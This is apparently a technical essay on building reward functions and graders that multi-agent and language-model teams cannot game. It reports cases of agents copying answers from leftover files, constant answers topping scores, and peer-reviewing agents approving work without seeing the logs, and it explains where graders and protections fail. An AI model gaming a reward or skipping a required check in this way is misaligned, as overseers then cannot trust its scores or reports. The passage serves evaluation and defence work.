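Before training, the designer should score a team that does nothing, one that always gives the same answer, one that guesses, and one in which a single member works while the others idle. All should score close to zero. In the crate game, the idle team earns 2. Subtracting 2 from every entry brings that score to zero without changing the best joint action or the tipping point. If one agent can legitimately do the task alone, a high score for the team with one working member means only that the task doesn't need a team.

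Simple failures of this test do occur. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes ticket-rule tasks that counted an agent as successful when it returned nothing. *SMACv2* (2022) trained StarCraft teams whose members could see only their own identity number and the time step. These teams failed to learn a good policy on only four SMAC maps, so a high score on many of the others doesn't show that agents respond to what they see.

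Giving the same answer every time scores especially well when one answer is much more common than the other. In one Avalon-M1 environment, agents wrote a graphics driver, and the expected result was failure in 93% of the visible test cases for compiling small graphics programs. Drivers that always reported failure earned the three highest scores, 0.71 to 0.76, while the best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

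One fix is to score answers by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. Suppose 93 of 100 correct answers are "fail" and seven are "pass", with "pass" as the positive answer:

| Answers | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always "pass" | 7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 on average |
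| Right on 80% of each kind | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |

The useless constant answer scores higher on accuracy than the program that is right 80% of the time, but lower on J. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests graders written by language models, uses J scaled so that constant verdicts score 0 and perfect ones score 100.

Multiplying the two rates instead also gives constant answers a score of zero, but a coin flip scores 0.25. Zarov and colleagues found this fault in an environment for testing cryptography programs. They calculated that a guesser would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine program. In a chemistry task, agents could score 0.67 by copying the input as their answer, more than the average wrong answer from a genuine attempt. The trivial teams should therefore include ones that guess and ones that copy.

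J is noisy when one kind of answer is rare. With only seven "pass" cases, getting one more right raises J by 0.14. The developers don't compare training with and without these corrections, so the evidence shows that the faults existed but doesn't show how much fixing them improved the trained team.

### Keep the grader out of reach

A fair scoring formula doesn't help if agents can read the answers or change the score. Avalon-M1's agents can rewrite almost any file in their workspace, so its developers keep reference answers on a separate server and add hidden tests only at grading time. They also limit feedback to correctness, scores and counts. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models copied solutions from version history and leftover files. Its developers then removed those sources and restored protected test files in case agents had changed them.

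*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested such protections on agents that use tools. Together, they cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant change in task success. Used alone, stricter separation of the grader reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricted file access reduced them by 36.9%. However, these agents weren't training against the protected grader, and a team that trains on it for a long time has more chances to find the remaining exploits.

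An honest run doesn't prove that the grader is secure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks with shortcuts in a collection called AutoLab, though several agents solved some of them honestly. It recommends a new audit whenever the task, the grader or the scoring changes. Zarov and colleagues had to fix protective checks that blocked honest programs. They also avoided cancelling the grade when a protection failed, because agents could then break the protection deliberately to escape a low score.

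### Reward evidence when agents check each other

Teammates can also act as graders, as in the code-review experiments. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a shared reward can undermine their grading. Two language-model agents each solve a task, then accept or reject the other's work. They are allowed to accept it only after receiving the complete log of that work. In the main test, the logs are too long to send, so the agents should always reject. But both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct.

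The work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points per verdict on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents remember earlier episodes and gradually learn to break the rule. Without further training, both agents running Qwen3.6-27B accepted in 65.0% of episodes.

A penalty for accepting faulty work would have to be large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. If a share p of the work is correct, rejecting without the log pays more only when

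λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The agents' incentive to skip the check grows as they get better at their tasks, so the penalty has to exceed about 11 when 87% of the work is correct and 196 when 99% is.

PROVE's training reward depends on the evidence instead:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

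Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of p. When the log arrives, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check. A program outside the agents' control checks whether the log arrived. The agents still see the original points during the game, but training does not use those points.

After training on 192 interactions of six episodes each, both agents accepted in 1.0% of episodes in ten-episode tests on new tasks. They solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. When the logs could be sent, the agents accepted 92% of the time once a complete log had arrived, the same rate as before training, so they hadn't learned to reject everything. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an agent in an untrained pair.

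PROVE also rewards agents for solving their own tasks. In a shorter training run without that reward, task success was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% with it. When the same model plays two roles, training it for one can therefore make it worse at the other.

The experiment covers one environment, pairs of agents and ten held-out task sequences. Luo and colleagues didn't train a version with a large penalty, so their claim that the method works better than penalties rests on a calculation. The method also needs a rule that a program can check. Their program looked for an exact copy of the log, so it counted some supported acceptances as unsupported. When logs could be sent, about 36% of the trained agents' acceptances that it counted as unsupported followed a complete log in a slightly different text format.

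### Limit what one event can pay

A single very large reward, such as the 100 points the cube gave each robot, can outweigh all the other rewards in an episode. If the software limits each reward to 2 points, the most a robot can normally earn in a step, touching the cube gives a team of ten 20 points instead of 1,000. The designer can test the limit by inserting one extreme reward and checking whether the team's behaviour changes.

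In experiments with language models, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the cap on reward reduced the reward the models collected but improved their answers in direct comparisons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two methods that make it harder to gain reward by repeating reasoning steps. One caps the reward for each step, and the other limits how much the reward can change between neighbouring steps.

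A ceiling on rewards can hide real differences between good and excellent results, and it doesn't stop small rewards from adding up. It also doesn't stop every attack. If an attacker changes the reward for lifting together from 10 to −6, limiting rewards to the crate game's normal range only raises it to −5, and the robots still learn to wait.

### Remove or replace a team member

The team reward alone can't show which agents matter. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two systems, each with two agents that choose 0 or 1 at random. The first system submits agent 1's choice, and the second submits agent 2's. The rewards have the same distribution in both systems, although a different agent determines them in each.

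The designer therefore has to remove an agent, or replace it with another model, and measure the intended objective again. If performance doesn't drop, the agent may be free riding. If it drops a lot, the team relies on that agent, which is useful to know if an attacker could corrupt it.

Removing an agent and replacing its model can give different results. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing an agent lowered success in 91% of comparisons, while replacing its model had a much smaller effect, often a slightly positive one. Removal tests whether the team needs the role, whereas replacement tests whether it needs that particular model. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) adds that removal changes what later agents see, so part of the drop may come from their being in an unfamiliar situation. Removing one agent at a time can also miss backups, because if two agents find the same evidence, removing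 either has no effect, but removing both could ruin the result.

Replacing agents with unreliable ones tests whether the team can recover, but a team that copes with one unreliable member may still fail with several. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.4% of answers right when one colleague overlooked its first request. Its accuracy fell to 19.6% when three colleagues failed in different ways.

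### Search for the smallest change that flips the behaviour

The last step is to find out how wrong the reward could be before the team learns something else. In the crate game, the reward for a joint lift is 10. Robots that start out equally likely to lift or wait still learn to lift unless that reward falls below 2, a change of 8. If they start by lifting 35% of the time, the limit is 8, a change of 2. More early practice at lifting together would therefore make the same reward table much less fragile.

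Wu and colleagues can calculate nearly the smallest change in rewards that produces a chosen equilibrium, but only in games between two opponents. For a large team, the designer has to change reward terms one at a time and retrain after each change. Testing three sizes of change to each of 20 reward terms, with five runs per size, takes 300 training runs and can still miss a smaller change that combines several terms.

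*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, for a grader that only passes or fails answers, the direction and strength of the learning signal depend on Youden's J, the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the grader rejects 30% of correct answers, J reaches zero when it accepts 70% of wrong ones, and training favours wrong answers if it accepts any more. But J averages over all wrong answers. Even if the grader accepts only 2% of them, which gives a high J, a team can still learn to exploit it if that 2% includes a kind of answer that always passes.
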